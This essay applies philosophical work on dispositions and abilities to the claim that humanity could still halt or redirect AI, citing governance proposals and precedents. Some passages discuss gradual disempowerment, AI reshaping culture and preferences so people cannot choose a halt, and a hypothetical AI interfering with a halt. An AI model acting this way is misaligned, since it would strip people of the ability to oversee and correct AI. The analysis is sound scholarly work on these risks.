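# Finkish and masked dispositions in claims that humans could still redirect AI

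## What it means to say that humans could still redirect AI

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humanity could still change AI's course if it chose to. This is the redirection claim. They usually make it in reply to the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning machines about as capable as people in general) and then superintelligence (machines far more capable than people) will arrive whatever anyone wants. Whether the claim is true depends partly on facts about companies, governments and computer chips. It also depends on what "could if it chose to" means, and philosophers have found several problems in interpreting that phrase.

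The journalist Garrison Lovely made the claim in the newsletter *Obsolete* in July 2025, arguing that technology comes from human choices under the pressure of powerful forces and that "We have the agency to shape those forces". Lovely was arguing against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told an interviewer in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible. David Krueger's *AI is not inevitable* (2025) announced a nonprofit that aims to end the race to superintelligence, and described half of its task as showing people that, at least for now, "they still have power". Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to stop short of AGI, ends the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) with a chapter, *The choice before us*, that calls the supposed inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

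These three write about the possible end of humanity, but others reach a similar view from different concerns. Kate Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, worries about miners, content moderators and people who live near data centres. She objects to the idea that technology arrives and society adapts, because it makes change look inevitable when people are choosing it. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, made a similar argument on a Carnegie Council podcast.

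It is easy to slide from saying that human decisions produce the course of AI to saying that humans could decide differently and get a different course. The redirection claim is the bolder of these statements and needs its own support. (Human decisions produce a bank run too, and the depositors in the queue can't call it off.)

### A power that nobody is using

These writers claim that humanity has the power to change course but isn't using it. None of them predicts that humanity will change course, and Krueger says there is no guarantee of it. The power is hard to verify because watching what people do with AI won't reveal it, just as watching someone sit in a chair all afternoon won't reveal whether they can stand.

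A glass that has never broken can still be fragile. Fragility is a disposition, a property that shows itself under certain conditions. The condition that sets off a disposition is called its trigger (or "stimulus"), and what happens as a result is called its manifestation. For the glass, the trigger is a knock and the manifestation is breaking.

Abilities, like dispositions, can exist unexercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. A glass has dispositions but no abilities, because it isn't an agent. A person's power to speak French is an ability, but their power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence isn't normally something one does. So people who claim that humans could still redirect AI are attributing to an agent, humanity, the power to perform an action, changing AI's course.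 This is a stronger claim than that AI's course is sensitive to what humans do.

Abilities can also be general or specific. The encyclopedia's example is a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with racquet and ball. This player has the specific ability to serve, which means having both the competence and the position to use it here and now. Without a racquet and ball, and miles from any court, the player would still have the training, and so the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability.

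Much of the evidence offered for the redirection claim bears on the general form. Lovely appeals to history, and Krueger points to nuclear weapons, while granting that they have slowly spread. *Keep the Future Human* has a longer list of things that governments have limited, from space weapons to eugenics. These precedents show that people have succeeded before, but not that they are in a position to do so today, which is what the word "still" implies. Will Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, warns that key decisions across global society may soon pass from humans to machines. If that happened, people might keep their knowledge of treaties and inspections but no longer be in a position to use it.

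### How to judge a "would"

The obvious reading of the claim that humans could still redirect AI is that its course would change if humanity chose to change it. This reading fits the conditional analysis of ability, according to which an agent can do something if and only if the agent would do it on choosing or trying to. Applied to objects, the same idea is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if someone struck it.

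The standard way to tell whether a sentence like that is true, in the version by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that the encyclopedia sets out, is to look at the nearest situation in which the first half is true and see whether the second half is true there as well. The nearest situation is the one that differs from how things actually are only as much as it must to make the first half true. Suppose a thin glass stands on a shelf above a stone floor. It would break if it fell, because in the nearest situation in which it falls, the glass is still thin and the floor is still stone. It might instead land on a mattress that somebody has dragged into the kitchen, but that situation is further from the actual one, so it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

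This method involves checking whether the glass breaks in the nearest situation where it falls, however remote that situation is, and normally without considering how it came to fall. So "if it fell onto stone, it would break" remains true even if the glass is locked in a vault where nothing could ever disturb it.

### Finks, masks and mimics

Philosophers long took the conditional account of fragility to be more or less obvious. In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample involving an electrical wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Suppose a live wire is attached to a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power the moment a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, yet current would not flow if a conductor did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006) explains that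 the machine can also work in reverse. Attached to a dead wire, it makes the wire live on contact, so the conditional is true even though the untouched wire has no disposition to conduct.

A fink is something that removes (or adds) a disposition as soon as its trigger occurs. The best-known example comes from David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997). A sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. He leaves it unchanged but watches it, resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile, in time to stop it from breaking.

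The sorcerer's disposition to protect the glass means it would survive every blow, but Lewis still calls it fragile because it exactly matches the other glasses off the same production line, and nobody doubts that those are fragile. He takes a thing's dispositions to depend on what the thing is like in itself, together with the laws of nature, so exact duplicates must share them.

One objection is that the spell would work too late to save the glass unless it worked instantly, which would require a kind of causation that the world doesn't contain. Lewis replies that manifestations take time, since cracks have to spread, so a fink needs only to interrupt the process before it finishes. By that standard, an ordinary fast circuit-breaker is a fink for electrocution. *Unfinkable dispositions* gives an even more everyday example, in which someone stands ready to douse a flammable object with water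 when a flame comes near, so that it can no longer catch fire.

A mask stops a disposition from showing itself but leaves the disposition in place. Mark Johnston introduces the idea in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) with the example of a fragile glass cup that has packing inside. When such a cup shatters, a few bonds break first, then the cup deforms, and then many bonds break at once. The packing prevents the deformation, so the process stops at the first stage, but the cup is still as fragile as before.

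Alexander Bird described much the same thing in 1998 and called it an antidote. A poison remains poisonous even when the person who swallows it has taken the remedy. Markus Schrenk recounts another of Bird's examples in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to a catastrophic chain reaction, but boron rods slide in when the radioactivity rises and absorb the radiation. Bird's *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004) explains how antidotes differ from finks. A disposition shows itself because of something in the object and suitable conditions around it. A fink removes the thing in the object, while an antidote disturbs the conditions. An antidote can do this long before the trigger, just as a person can take a remedy before the poison.

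Masks can also be partial. Bubble wrap may only lower the chance that a dropped glass breaks, or let it crack where it would have shattered. Gus Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, argues that this is still masking, and that wrapping masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. So a mask can be in place for years without any sign of it. Turyn also describes a novice sorcerer who doesn't yet trust the protective spell and wraps the glass first, so that the glass has both a mask and a fink.

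The remaining troublemaker is the mimic, something that produces the usual effect of a disposition by another route. Lewis's story, which he credits more or less to Daniel Nolan, is about a styrofoam dish. Styrofoam makes a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. The Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would therefore end up broken if struck, though not because it is fragile in the ordinary way. (Lewis himself wasn't sure whether calling it fragile would be false or only misleading. Johnston's case is cleaner: an angel offended by a gaudy gold chalice has decided to shatter it if anyone drops it, and nobody would call the gold fragile on that account.)

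Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the conditional account of dispositions by saying that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Their view implies that two glasses alike in every internal respect can differ in their dispositions because one of them is in a box, which Lewis refused to accept.

### Deciding to halt, and halting

Johnston, Lewis and Bird wrote about cups, poisons and colours, and did not extend their cases to the claim that humans could still redirect AI. That extension needs a more detailed example than "changing course". Suppose that governments decide to halt the training of the most capable AI models worldwide. Krueger sketches how a stop could work. Advanced AI chips come from concentrated supply chains, so governments could get rid of the chips and the factories that make them, then verify and enforce the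 arrangement among themselves. Aguirre proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. A halt to training is simpler than either plan, and it has a clear trigger, the decision, and a clear manifestation, the end of training.

Even when there are good reasons for a halt, people must first choose to halt and then carry out that decision. Krueger thinks that the barriers are political, not technical, but political barriers can arise at either step. A government can obstruct the decision by refusing to agree to a halt, or keep it from being carried out by signing the agreement and then training models in secret.

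The conditional "if humanity chose to halt training, training would stop" takes the decision as given and concerns only whether it would be carried out. The effects of finks, masks and mimics on this conditional are easiest to see in invented cases, alongside a contrasting case in which the difficulty is in making the decision.

| | The case | Would training stop if humanity chose to halt it? | Is the ability there? |
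|---|---|---|---|
| Fink | The decision sets off a revolt in which legislatures repeal the regulators' powers before any order takes hold | No | Yes, until the decision |
| Mask | The regulators keep their powers, but companies have arranged matters so that courts suspend every order | No | Yes, throughout |
| Mimic | The regulators have no power at all, but a saboteur waits for the announcement and then disables the data centres | Yes | No |
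| Choice out of reach | Everyone would obey the order at once, but nobody is able to bring themselves to give it | Yes | Disputed |

The "yes" against the fink and the mask carries over from the glass, but one may doubt how much it shows. Perhaps only a general ability survives a mask, like that of the player without a racquet. The human case also raises a difficulty that the glass doesn't, because legislators, judges and chief executives are part of humanity, while the sorcerer is not part of the glass. Turyn reports that philosophers still disagree about whether something inside a thing can fink or mask that thing's own dispositions. Randolph Clarke and Simon Kittle think it can, and Choi denies it. An example of Bird's suggests it can. An irascible man who believes that anger is a sin feels his temper rising. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he has finked his own irascibility.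 If he bites his tongue instead, Bird would be inclined to call that an antidote.

Whether humanity could still halt training may depend largely on what one counts as humanity. Turyn distinguishes the glass, whose fragility the bubble wrap masks, from the glass and wrap taken together, which are not disposed to break. Similarly, someone who counts the people together with all their present courts and companies as humanity could say that it lacks the ability to halt training, while someone who counts only the people could say that it has the ability but that the ability is masked. They could agree about every court and company and still give different answers. An AI system that interfered with the halt from outside any human institution would be closer to the sorcerer than to the wrap.

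Finks and masks make the conditional "if governments decided to halt AI, it would halt" false although the ability is there. The opposite error arises at the choosing step, where the conditional stays true when governments cannot make that decision, although the ability may be gone. People judge a "would" by considering the nearest situation in which governments decide on a halt, however remote it is. In that situation the order is given and the data centres shut down, so the conditional counts as true. The philosopher Keith Lehrer made the point in 1968 with a person who would take a red sweet if they chose to, but whose horror of red sweets rules out choosing one.

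This indifference to how the trigger comes about does no harm with a glass, since a glass locked in a vault is still fragile. But the trigger of an ability is a choice, which must be made by the agent who is supposed to have the ability. If the agent can't make that choice, the truth of "would if it chose to" seems poor evidence for "can". Proof of perfect compliance with a halt, with every chip on a register and an inspector in every data centre, would therefore establish that the halt would be carried out if humanity chose it, but leave open whether humanity could make that choice.

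## The view that humanity can because it would if it chose to

Finks, masks and unavailable choices are all problems for the conditional analysis of ability, but philosophers have defended versions of it for more than two centuries because it gets so many ordinary cases right. The analysis must be stated in terms of what someone would do if they tried, because stating it in terms of what they could do if they tried would explain one ability by appealing to another.

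If an ordinary adult tried to raise her arm, she would succeed, and if she tried to jump over her house, she would fail. This matches what anyone would say she can and can't do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that even people who reject the analysis owe an explanation of why it comes so close to the truth.

David Hume suggested a similar view in 1748. He thought the old quarrel over liberty and necessity was about words, and that liberty could only mean the power to act or not act, depending on what one wills. He wrote that everyone has this "hypothetical liberty" unless they are "a prisoner and in chains".

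G. E. Moore used the idea in *Ethics* (1912) to make sense of things that people could have done but didn't. His example, which J. L. Austin's *Ifs and Cans* (1956) examines at length, is that he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, but the two cases plainly differ. Moore suggested, without being sure of it, that "I could have walked the mile" just means "I would have walked it if I had chosen to". That can be true even if everything has a cause, since a different choice would have been a different cause. Moore also warned that believing only one future can happen doesn't imply fatalism, the belief that the result will be the same whatever anyone chooses.

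A. J. Ayer's *Freedom and Necessity* (1954) used the same conditional in its account of free action, but Ayer didn't think that "would have if one had chosen" was enough on its own for "could have acted otherwise". He held that the action must also be voluntary in a way that a kleptomaniac's theft is not, and that the person must not have been compelled by anyone to choose as they did.

The analysis appeals mainly because it separates what someone lacks the power to do from what they don't want to do. A man who spends all Sunday indoors may be locked in, or he may like it there. To tell which, we can ask what would happen if he tried the door. Similarly, if a government has never restricted the training of AI models, we can ask whether companies would stop if it ordered them to.

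### Power over an issue

Hume, Moore and Ayer were writing about individuals. Groups need their own version, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave in *Toward a theory of social power* (1972). He complained that despite a large literature, nobody had a framework precise enough for questions such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country. He starts from the idea that power is a matter of getting what one wants. His account concerns issues, meaning questions that could go more than one way, such as whether a bill passes. Roughly, a person has power over that issue if the bill would pass if they wanted it to, and would fail if they wanted it to fail. A group has power over it if the same is true of what its members want together.

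On Goldman's test, someone has power over an outcome only if she would get it if she wanted it and would avoid it if she wanted to. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) discusses a case that goes back to Goldman, in which a farmer has a machine that can produce rain on a dry day but can't prevent rain on a wet one. The farmer needs rain, intends to switch the machine on if none comes, and wakes to find it pouring. Abizadeh argues that she has ensured that it rains without causing it. But she would still have got a wet day if she had wanted a dry one, so on Goldman's test she had no power that morning over whether it rained. In the case of AI, hardly anyone doubts that humanity would get more capable systems if it wanted them. The dispute is over the redirection claim, that humanity would also get a halt if it wanted one.

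A middling country could have some power over a worldwide halt even if no country could bring one about alone. In an example from Abizadeh, three assassins push a car over a cliff with their victim in the boot. Any two of them would have been strong enough, but one would not. No single assassin was therefore necessary or sufficient, yet each helped to kill the victim. Abizadeh concludes that people can have power together with others even when they can neither produce nor prevent the outcome alone.

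### What would follow if governments acted

The fullest popular version of the AI argument is Lovely's Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Lovely points out that the computing power to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had existed for more than a decade before anyone trained it, because people hadn't known whether it was worth doing. Lovely uses this example to dispute Altman's line that technology happens because it is possible.

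A technology entrepreneur said that regulating AI is impossible "unless you control every line of written code". Lovely replies that this might be so if anyone could build AGI on a laptop, but building it takes enormous arrays of supercomputers, and a near-monopoly makes the chips. Governments could therefore require cloud computing companies to halt training runs that break the rules, and could set the threshold so that it affects only developers who can spend more than $100 million on a single run. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, likewise proposes an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one neural network. Aguirre admits that global coordination would be difficult, but thinks it more feasible than it seems.

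Lovely also argues that governments have reasons to act that companies lack, since they care about employment and social stability as well as growth. In some ways a halt should be easier than giving up fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because the world doesn't yet depend on AGI.

This is good evidence that training would stop if governments decided to stop it. But it depends on the facts about chips, which can change. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model for far less than $100 million, a threshold at that level would miss it, and governments would have many more developers to watch.

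### Technologies that people turned down

The other support for the claim is historical. Aguirre lists human cloning, engineering of the human germ line (the genes that people pass on to their children), eugenics and advanced bioweapons as technologies that humanity chose not to develop or chose to stop advancing. Lovely's examples also include cloning and gene editing, along with recombinant DNA, nuclear power and weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and several banned weapons. These examples differ a good deal in how far people refused the technology.

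Human cloning comes closest to a case where humanity simply chose not to use a technology. As Lovely says, nobody has cloned a person, although it has been technically possible for over a decade. But few people wanted to, and no large company was counting on it. Governments also banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies relied on them.

The refusal to edit the human germ line has already failed once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison, which Lovely fairly counts as restraint, but the girls had already been born. The norm is under pressure again from startups that aim to optimise human embryos genetically, mostly to prevent disease but also for traits such as intelligence. Vesoulis (2026) describes them in *Unnatural Selection*. Some of their backers see this as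 an answer to the dangers of advanced AI.

Eugenics is an odd item on the list, because governments in the United States and Germany sterilised very large numbers of people under eugenic laws before they gave it up. It fits Aguirre's description of something humanity chose to stop, but people who want to stop superintelligence hope to do so before it causes harm. Bioweapons are an even worse precedent for carrying out a choice to stop, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans them and then ran a huge bioweapons programme in secret.

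In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, but they never refused the technology. Within two years the United States had guidelines for doing the experiments, and an industry grew out of them. In Lovely's own words, biologists "initially banned and then successfully regulated" the research.

The most encouraging case may be the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator and aerosol chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. These chemicals were profitable and already in wide use, but their makers stopped producing them. It helped that the makers had substitutes to sell. Lovely and Aguirre propose a substitute for AGI, saying that people could keep existing AI and go on developing specialised systems for medicine and science.

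Nuclear weapons are hard to classify. Lovely reports that countries abandoned most of their roughly three dozen weapons programmes, and that the number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths since its peak in 1986. Nine countries still have nuclear weapons. Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who doubts it was certain that anyone else would have built the bomb if the United States hadn't done so during the Second World War. If Zelikow is right, the bomb wasn't inevitable, but it doesn't follow that anyone was in a position to turn it down.

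On the whole, these cases are better evidence that governments can carry out a ban than that they will choose one while a technology still looks very profitable. Recombinant DNA was perhaps the most commercially promising technology on the lists, and scientists resumed work on it almost immediately. The evidence is also somewhat weaker because people looking for successes compiled the lists.

### Whether believing in inevitability makes it true

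Those who claim that humans could still redirect AI also have a practical reason to repeat the claim, since they think that telling people they have this ability helps to preserve it. A halt would require many people to press for it, and people seldom press for what they think can't happen. If enough of them believe that AGI is inevitable, nobody will organise against it, AGI will arrive, and the belief will seem to have been correct. Krueger, in *AI is not inevitable*, suspects that many people either don't realise how bad the situation is or don't feel that they can do anything about it. Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* that stories of inevitability leave people "disempowered, unable to see the alternative paths".

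Lovely also questions the motives of people who say AGI is inevitable, asking why they would bother to persuade others of it. This argument isn't very strong, because someone might sincerely believe AGI is inevitable and want others to prepare or invest.

Whether despair destroys the ability or only keeps people from using it depends on whether the conditional is about wanting a halt or deciding on one. Suppose everybody wants a halt, but nobody acts because each person assumes that no one else will. On a test like Goldman's, which depends on what would happen if people wanted a halt, they have no power over the matter, and they would regain it by losing their pessimism. On a test that depends on what would happen if they decided on a halt, training might well stop. If so, they have had the ability all along, and pessimism has only made them less likely to use it.

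The first version, on which having power means getting what one wants, creates a problem for people who make the redirection claim. Lovely says that large majorities of Americans have said no when asked whether they want superhuman AI, and Krueger says that polls show most people don't want superintelligence. Companies are trying to build it anyway, which looks like evidence that the public lacks this power. The natural reply is that answering a pollster isn't deciding anything, and that most Americans aren't humanity. But that reply relies on the second version, on which affirming the ability does little to preserve it. At most, affirming it helps indirectly, by getting people to act before the chance runs out.

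In either version, optimism can remove only the obstacles that pessimism created, so somebody still has to check whether a halt would work. Confidence will keep a sound bank open through a panic, but it won't help a bank that has already lost its depositors' money.

### Austin's missed putt

Austin thought that Moore had misunderstood the "if" in "I can if I choose". From "If I run, I pant" it follows that if I am not panting, I am not running, but it doesn't follow that I am panting. From "I can if I choose" it follows that I can, but not that if I can't, I don't choose to. Austin compares it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether or not anyone wants them.

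If Austin is right, a person who says that humanity could change AI's course if it chose to is saying unconditionally that it can. The "if" only raises the question of whether it will choose to. "Humanity would change course if it chose to" is a different statement. Austin took "I would have run a mile if I had chosen to" as a boast about the strength of character to carry out one's decisions, whereas he took "could have" to concern one's powers and opportunities.

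In his best-known objection to the analysis, he misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. It isn't true that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try, and missed. In the terms of the previous section, the nearest situation in which he tries is the actual one, and in that situation the ball stays out. So the analysis implies that he couldn't have holed it, which seems wrong for a good golfer and an easy putt. He missed without any fink or mask interfering, as competent people sometimes do.

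Governments might likewise fail to halt AI even though they were able to, just as a golfer can miss an easy putt. If they agreed to stop training the most capable models and the agreement collapsed within a year, it wouldn't follow that they had been unable to stop.

Defenders of the analysis can reply that it concerns only specific ability, which is being in a position to do the thing here and now. On this view, the golfer's miss showed that he lacked the specific ability on that occasion, though he kept his general ability to sink putts of that kind. Austin would not have accepted this reply, because he insisted that he could have holed the putt in conditions precisely as they were.

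The reply also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend the redirection claim. That claim is about humanity's position now, so on this reading a failed attempt would count against it directly. A general ability would survive the failure, but the evidence for it is thinner than in the golfer's case. He has holed hundreds of short putts, while humanity has a handful of bans on other technologies, several of them only partly effective. He will also get another putt at the next hole, whereas humanity might not get a second attempt at stopping superintelligence if it is as dangerous as Krueger and Aguirre fear.

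## The view that an ability is lost when the choice is out of reach

Austin's golfer could hole the putt even though it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried. In other cases, the conditional is true but the person still can't do the thing. These cases are more worrying for the redirection claim because, if humanity were in that position, people could still truthfully say that AI's course would change if humanity chose to change it, long after humanity had lost the ability.

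### The red sweets

In Lehrer's *Cans without Ifs* (1968), someone offers Lehrer a bowl of sweets, some of which are small red sugar balls. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he doesn't take one. Nothing physically prevents him, so if he had chosen to take a red sweet, he would have taken one. But his aversion makes it impossible for him to choose one, and Lehrer concludes that he is therefore unable to take one.

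We usually test a "would" claim by considering the nearest situation in which its condition holds, which here is one where Lehrer chooses a red sweet. In that situation his aversion must have lifted, at least for a moment, or he wouldn't have made that choice. His arm works and the bowl is within reach, so he takes the sweet and the conditional is true. But its truth depends on what he would do without the aversion, so it doesn't show whether he can take a red sweet while he still has it.

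Lehrer was replying to Bruce Aune, who, in *Hypotheticals and "Can"* (1967), had attacked an earlier version of the argument. That version used three statements: a man would do something if he chose to, he could do it only if he chose to, and he doesn't choose to. The last two imply that he can't do it. So if all three can be true together, "he would if he chose to" doesn't imply "he can". Aune objected that anyone who accepts the conditional analysis will deny that all three can be true together. By the same method, one could refute the definition of a brother as a male sibling just by supposing that some male sibling is an only child.

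Lehrer offered the sweets as a case in which all three are true. He also offered a more fanciful one, in which a demonic being has put a small object in his brain. He doesn't choose to act, so the being presses a button that paralyses him. He can't act, but he would have acted if he had chosen to, because then he wouldn't have been paralysed. This is much like Martin's machine running in reverse on a dead wire.

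Donald Davidson wasn't persuaded, and in a footnote that he added to *Freedom to Act* (1973) in 1977, he compares ability to solubility. Someone who thinks that "soluble" means "would dissolve in water" can't also accept that a thing is soluble only if it is in water, since then the only soluble things would be the ones that had dissolved. This is a fair reply to the three statements, but the example of the sweets doesn't depend on them. One can say that Lehrer's aversion, rather than his failure to choose a red sweet, makes him unable to take one. The conditional is still true and he still can't take one, so the example is still a counterexample.

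A defender could also say that the conditional analysis covers only non-psychological ability, which Lehrer has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the analysis was supposed to explain the ordinary notion of ability, which has both psychological and non-psychological requirements.

### What Chisholm added

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, had made the point about a murderer who would have held his fire if he had chosen to. If the murderer could not have chosen to, Chisholm says, then he could not have done anything except shoot. So "he could have done otherwise" follows from "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to" only if we add the premise that he could have chosen to do otherwise. Applying the conditional analysis to that premise would tell us only that he would have chosen differently if he had chosen to choose differently, and we would then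 have to ask whether he could have made that earlier choice.

Chisholm was arguing against the attempt to reconcile responsibility with determinism, the doctrine that earlier causes settle everything that happens. But if determinism removed abilities, it would remove all of them, with or without AI.

The missing premise is about whether good reasons to change course would lead people to decide to do so. In the case of AI, the evidence about chips and supply chains doesn't supply that premise either, because it concerns only whether such a decision would be carried out.

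Another of Chisholm's examples is a public official who would never ask for a bribe but can't resist letting one happen. If somebody lets him see that $10,000 in cash is about to appear behind his garage, he can't bring himself to prevent it. The example could also apply to a society's choices about AI. Voters might firmly reject a proposal to hand their government over to machines, yet be unable to bring themselves to stop a handover that happened through one convenience after another.

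### Repairs by Davidson and Peacocke

Davidson agreed that a conditional about choosing or trying leaves open whether the agent can choose or try. *Freedom to Act* therefore replaces the choice with beliefs and desires. Roughly, someone can do a thing intentionally if they would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. Coming to want something isn't an action, so Davidson thought it made no sense to ask whether someone can perform it.

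The encyclopedia points out that Lehrer's difficulty arises again. In his example, he would eat a red sweet if he wanted one, but his aversion makes him incapable of wanting one. Davidson rejected this kind of objection in another footnote, from 1979. He held that in a basic sense people are free to do something if all they lack is the right attitudes, and that whether they could have those attitudes is irrelevant "except in special circumstances".

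Davidson's sense of "can" is so broad that, he says, any of us could make a million dollars on the stock market, or even end the war, "if only we knew how." Humanity can no doubt halt AI in that sense too, but Lovely and Krueger presumably mean to offer people more hope than that. If anything counts as a special circumstance, a technology that shapes what people want surely does.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke kept the conditional but also required that the agent's trying be a close possibility, meaning one that we can't reasonably rely on not happening. For example, the possibility of toxic fumes entering a train carriage is distant if the carriage is properly insulated, but close if luggage just happens to be blocking the fumes, even though the air inside is equally clean. We can rely on Lehrer not to try for a red sweet, so Peacocke's account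 also implies that he can't take one.

The encyclopedia's counterexample replaces the aversion with an unpredictable mood. While the mood lasts, the person is as unable to take a red sweet as Lehrer was. But the mood might lift at any moment, so the possibility that they try is close, and Peacocke's account wrongly implies that they can take one. Public enthusiasms are often like this. During a craze for a new AI product, an electorate might be unable to vote against it, even though the craze might soon end.

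Peacocke's requirement also seems to rule out abilities that people have. An ancient author said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Chisholm quotes Thomas Reid's reply that this would praise Cato's constitution rather than Cato himself. Reid thought Cato had the power to do wrong but never used it. Anyone could have relied on Cato not to take a bribe, but it doesn't follow that he was unable to take one.

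Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that Lehrer and Chisholm's objection also holds against a more recent version of the conditional analysis, which Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017.

### How AI could put the choice out of reach

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose their influence over the future without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. Governments needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight, and even a harmful ideology needed living believers. If AI took over these roles, much of the pressure to give people what they want would disappear.

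Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice this and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." People might try to use the state to protect their jobs. But the companies that profit from replacing workers would spend some of those profits on influencing governments and public opinion, and each success would make them richer. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. It would also have more influence over what they think, which would make it harder for them to organise. The economy might be growing quickly and most people might be getting richer, so they would see little reason for alarm.

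Much of this is lobbying on a larger scale, and lobbying makes a decision less likely without making anyone incapable of it. Culture threatens the choosing step more directly because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, it shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Sahoo (2026) builds on this in *Memetic Capture*. People can tell when they can't find work or when their votes stop mattering, but they judge their culture by preferences they got from it. If AI gradually changed the culture, they might never feel that they had lost anything, because they would think they simply wanted different things.

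Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem. It would undermine elections, boycotts and public consultations, which all depend on somebody noticing a loss and objecting to it. Sahoo concludes that the safeguards have to be in place before the loss happens. One proposal is for citizens' assemblies with binding authority to set rules for whole classes of AI products before companies release them.

In one way this would be worse than Lehrer's predicament. He knows about his aversion and could ask a therapist to help him get rid of it, whereas people with the reflexivity problem wouldn't think they had a problem. But Sahoo probably overstates the case by saying that people can't recognise cultural disempowerment. Cultures have always formed their members' preferences, and some members have turned against their own culture anyway. Kulveit and colleagues are more careful, and say that one can still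 analyse how a culture affects people's welfare even if it largely determines what they want. AI seems more likely to reduce people's chance of noticing their disempowerment than to remove it, and we would have to measure by how much.

### What the conditional leaves out

An example with invented figures shows how much the conditional can leave out. Suppose there are good reasons to change AI's course, and at first the probability that they would lead to a decision to change it is 0.9. AI then alters what people read and want until that probability is only 0.05. Throughout, a decision would take effect with a probability of 0.8. If the course can change only through a decision, the probability that it changes is the product of the two, which falls from 0.72 to 0.04.

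| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that good reasons lead to a decision | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Chance that a decision takes effect | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the course changes | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Chance that it would change if humanity chose to change it | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Humanity's chance of changing course has fallen from 0.72 to 0.04, but the conditional in the last row still has a probability of 0.8. That probability would have fallen if the carrying-out step had been damaged instead. For example, if the chance of a decision had stayed at 0.9 and the chance of its taking effect had dropped to about 0.044, the chance of a change would again be 0.04, but the conditional's probability would be only about 0.044.

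This doesn't mean that the conditional is vacuously true. On the standard account, a "would" sentence is vacuously true when its first half is impossible, because there is no situation to check. Both "If seven were even, training would stop" and "If seven were even, training would continue" are therefore true. A decision with a probability of 0.05 is unlikely but possible, so there is a nearest situation in which humanity makes it. Whether the course changes in that situation depends on things like who controls the chips, so the conditional could have been false. We can learn from it about the carrying-out step, but not about the choosing step, where the damage was.

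In practice the 0.8 would probably fall too, because people whom AI had persuaded not to want a halt might not obey one. The example keeps it fixed to show that the conditional could still have a high probability even when there was almost no chance of a change.

### Can't and won't

The fall to 0.05 doesn't prove that humanity has lost an ability. The chance that a miser gives a thousand pounds to charity may be well below 0.05, but he can write a cheque as easily as anyone else. Perhaps humanity would be like the miser, able to change course but unwilling.

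In *Reply to Wiens*, Estlund (2015) argues that people can often do things they can't bring themselves to do. The dispute is about what justice can require of people, given that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. In his example, Bill is too lazy to carry his rubbish all the way to the kerb. It would be odd to say that Bill is unable to do it, and odder to excuse him on those grounds. Estlund borrows the conditional approach for the sake of argument and suggests that a person is able to do something if trying without giving up would tend to succeed.

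David Wiens thinks this counts too many people as able. He would count people as unable if they keep failing after repeated good-faith attempts, even if they fail only because they stop trying. Estlund replies with the case of Janna, who rightly believes that she must keep her money out of apartheid South Africa. She does so for a long time and forgoes tens of thousands of dollars, but eventually the cost wears her down and she invests. Wiens's account implies that she was unable to keep her money out and so had no duty to, which Estlund finds hard to believe.

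Governments that halted AI training and then gave up as the lost profits mounted would be in much the same position as Janna. If Estlund is right about her, they could have kept the halt going. Profit and rivalry are among the main obstacles to a halt today, and they seem to explain why governments won't stop rather than show that they can't. These obstacles therefore don't yet refute the redirection claim.

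Brennan (2014), in *Ought and Can; Can't vs Won't*, suggests that the line is less sharp than this. Just as some people behave compulsively, many of us might be "unable to be willing" to do certain things that morality would otherwise require. Even Estlund makes exceptions for extreme phobias and addictions, which would include Lehrer's aversion. He also describes someone climbing a very high ladder. On the lower rungs, the climber is reluctant to go on but still able to. Higher up, fear may stop them from thinking straight, and they may then be unable to climb.

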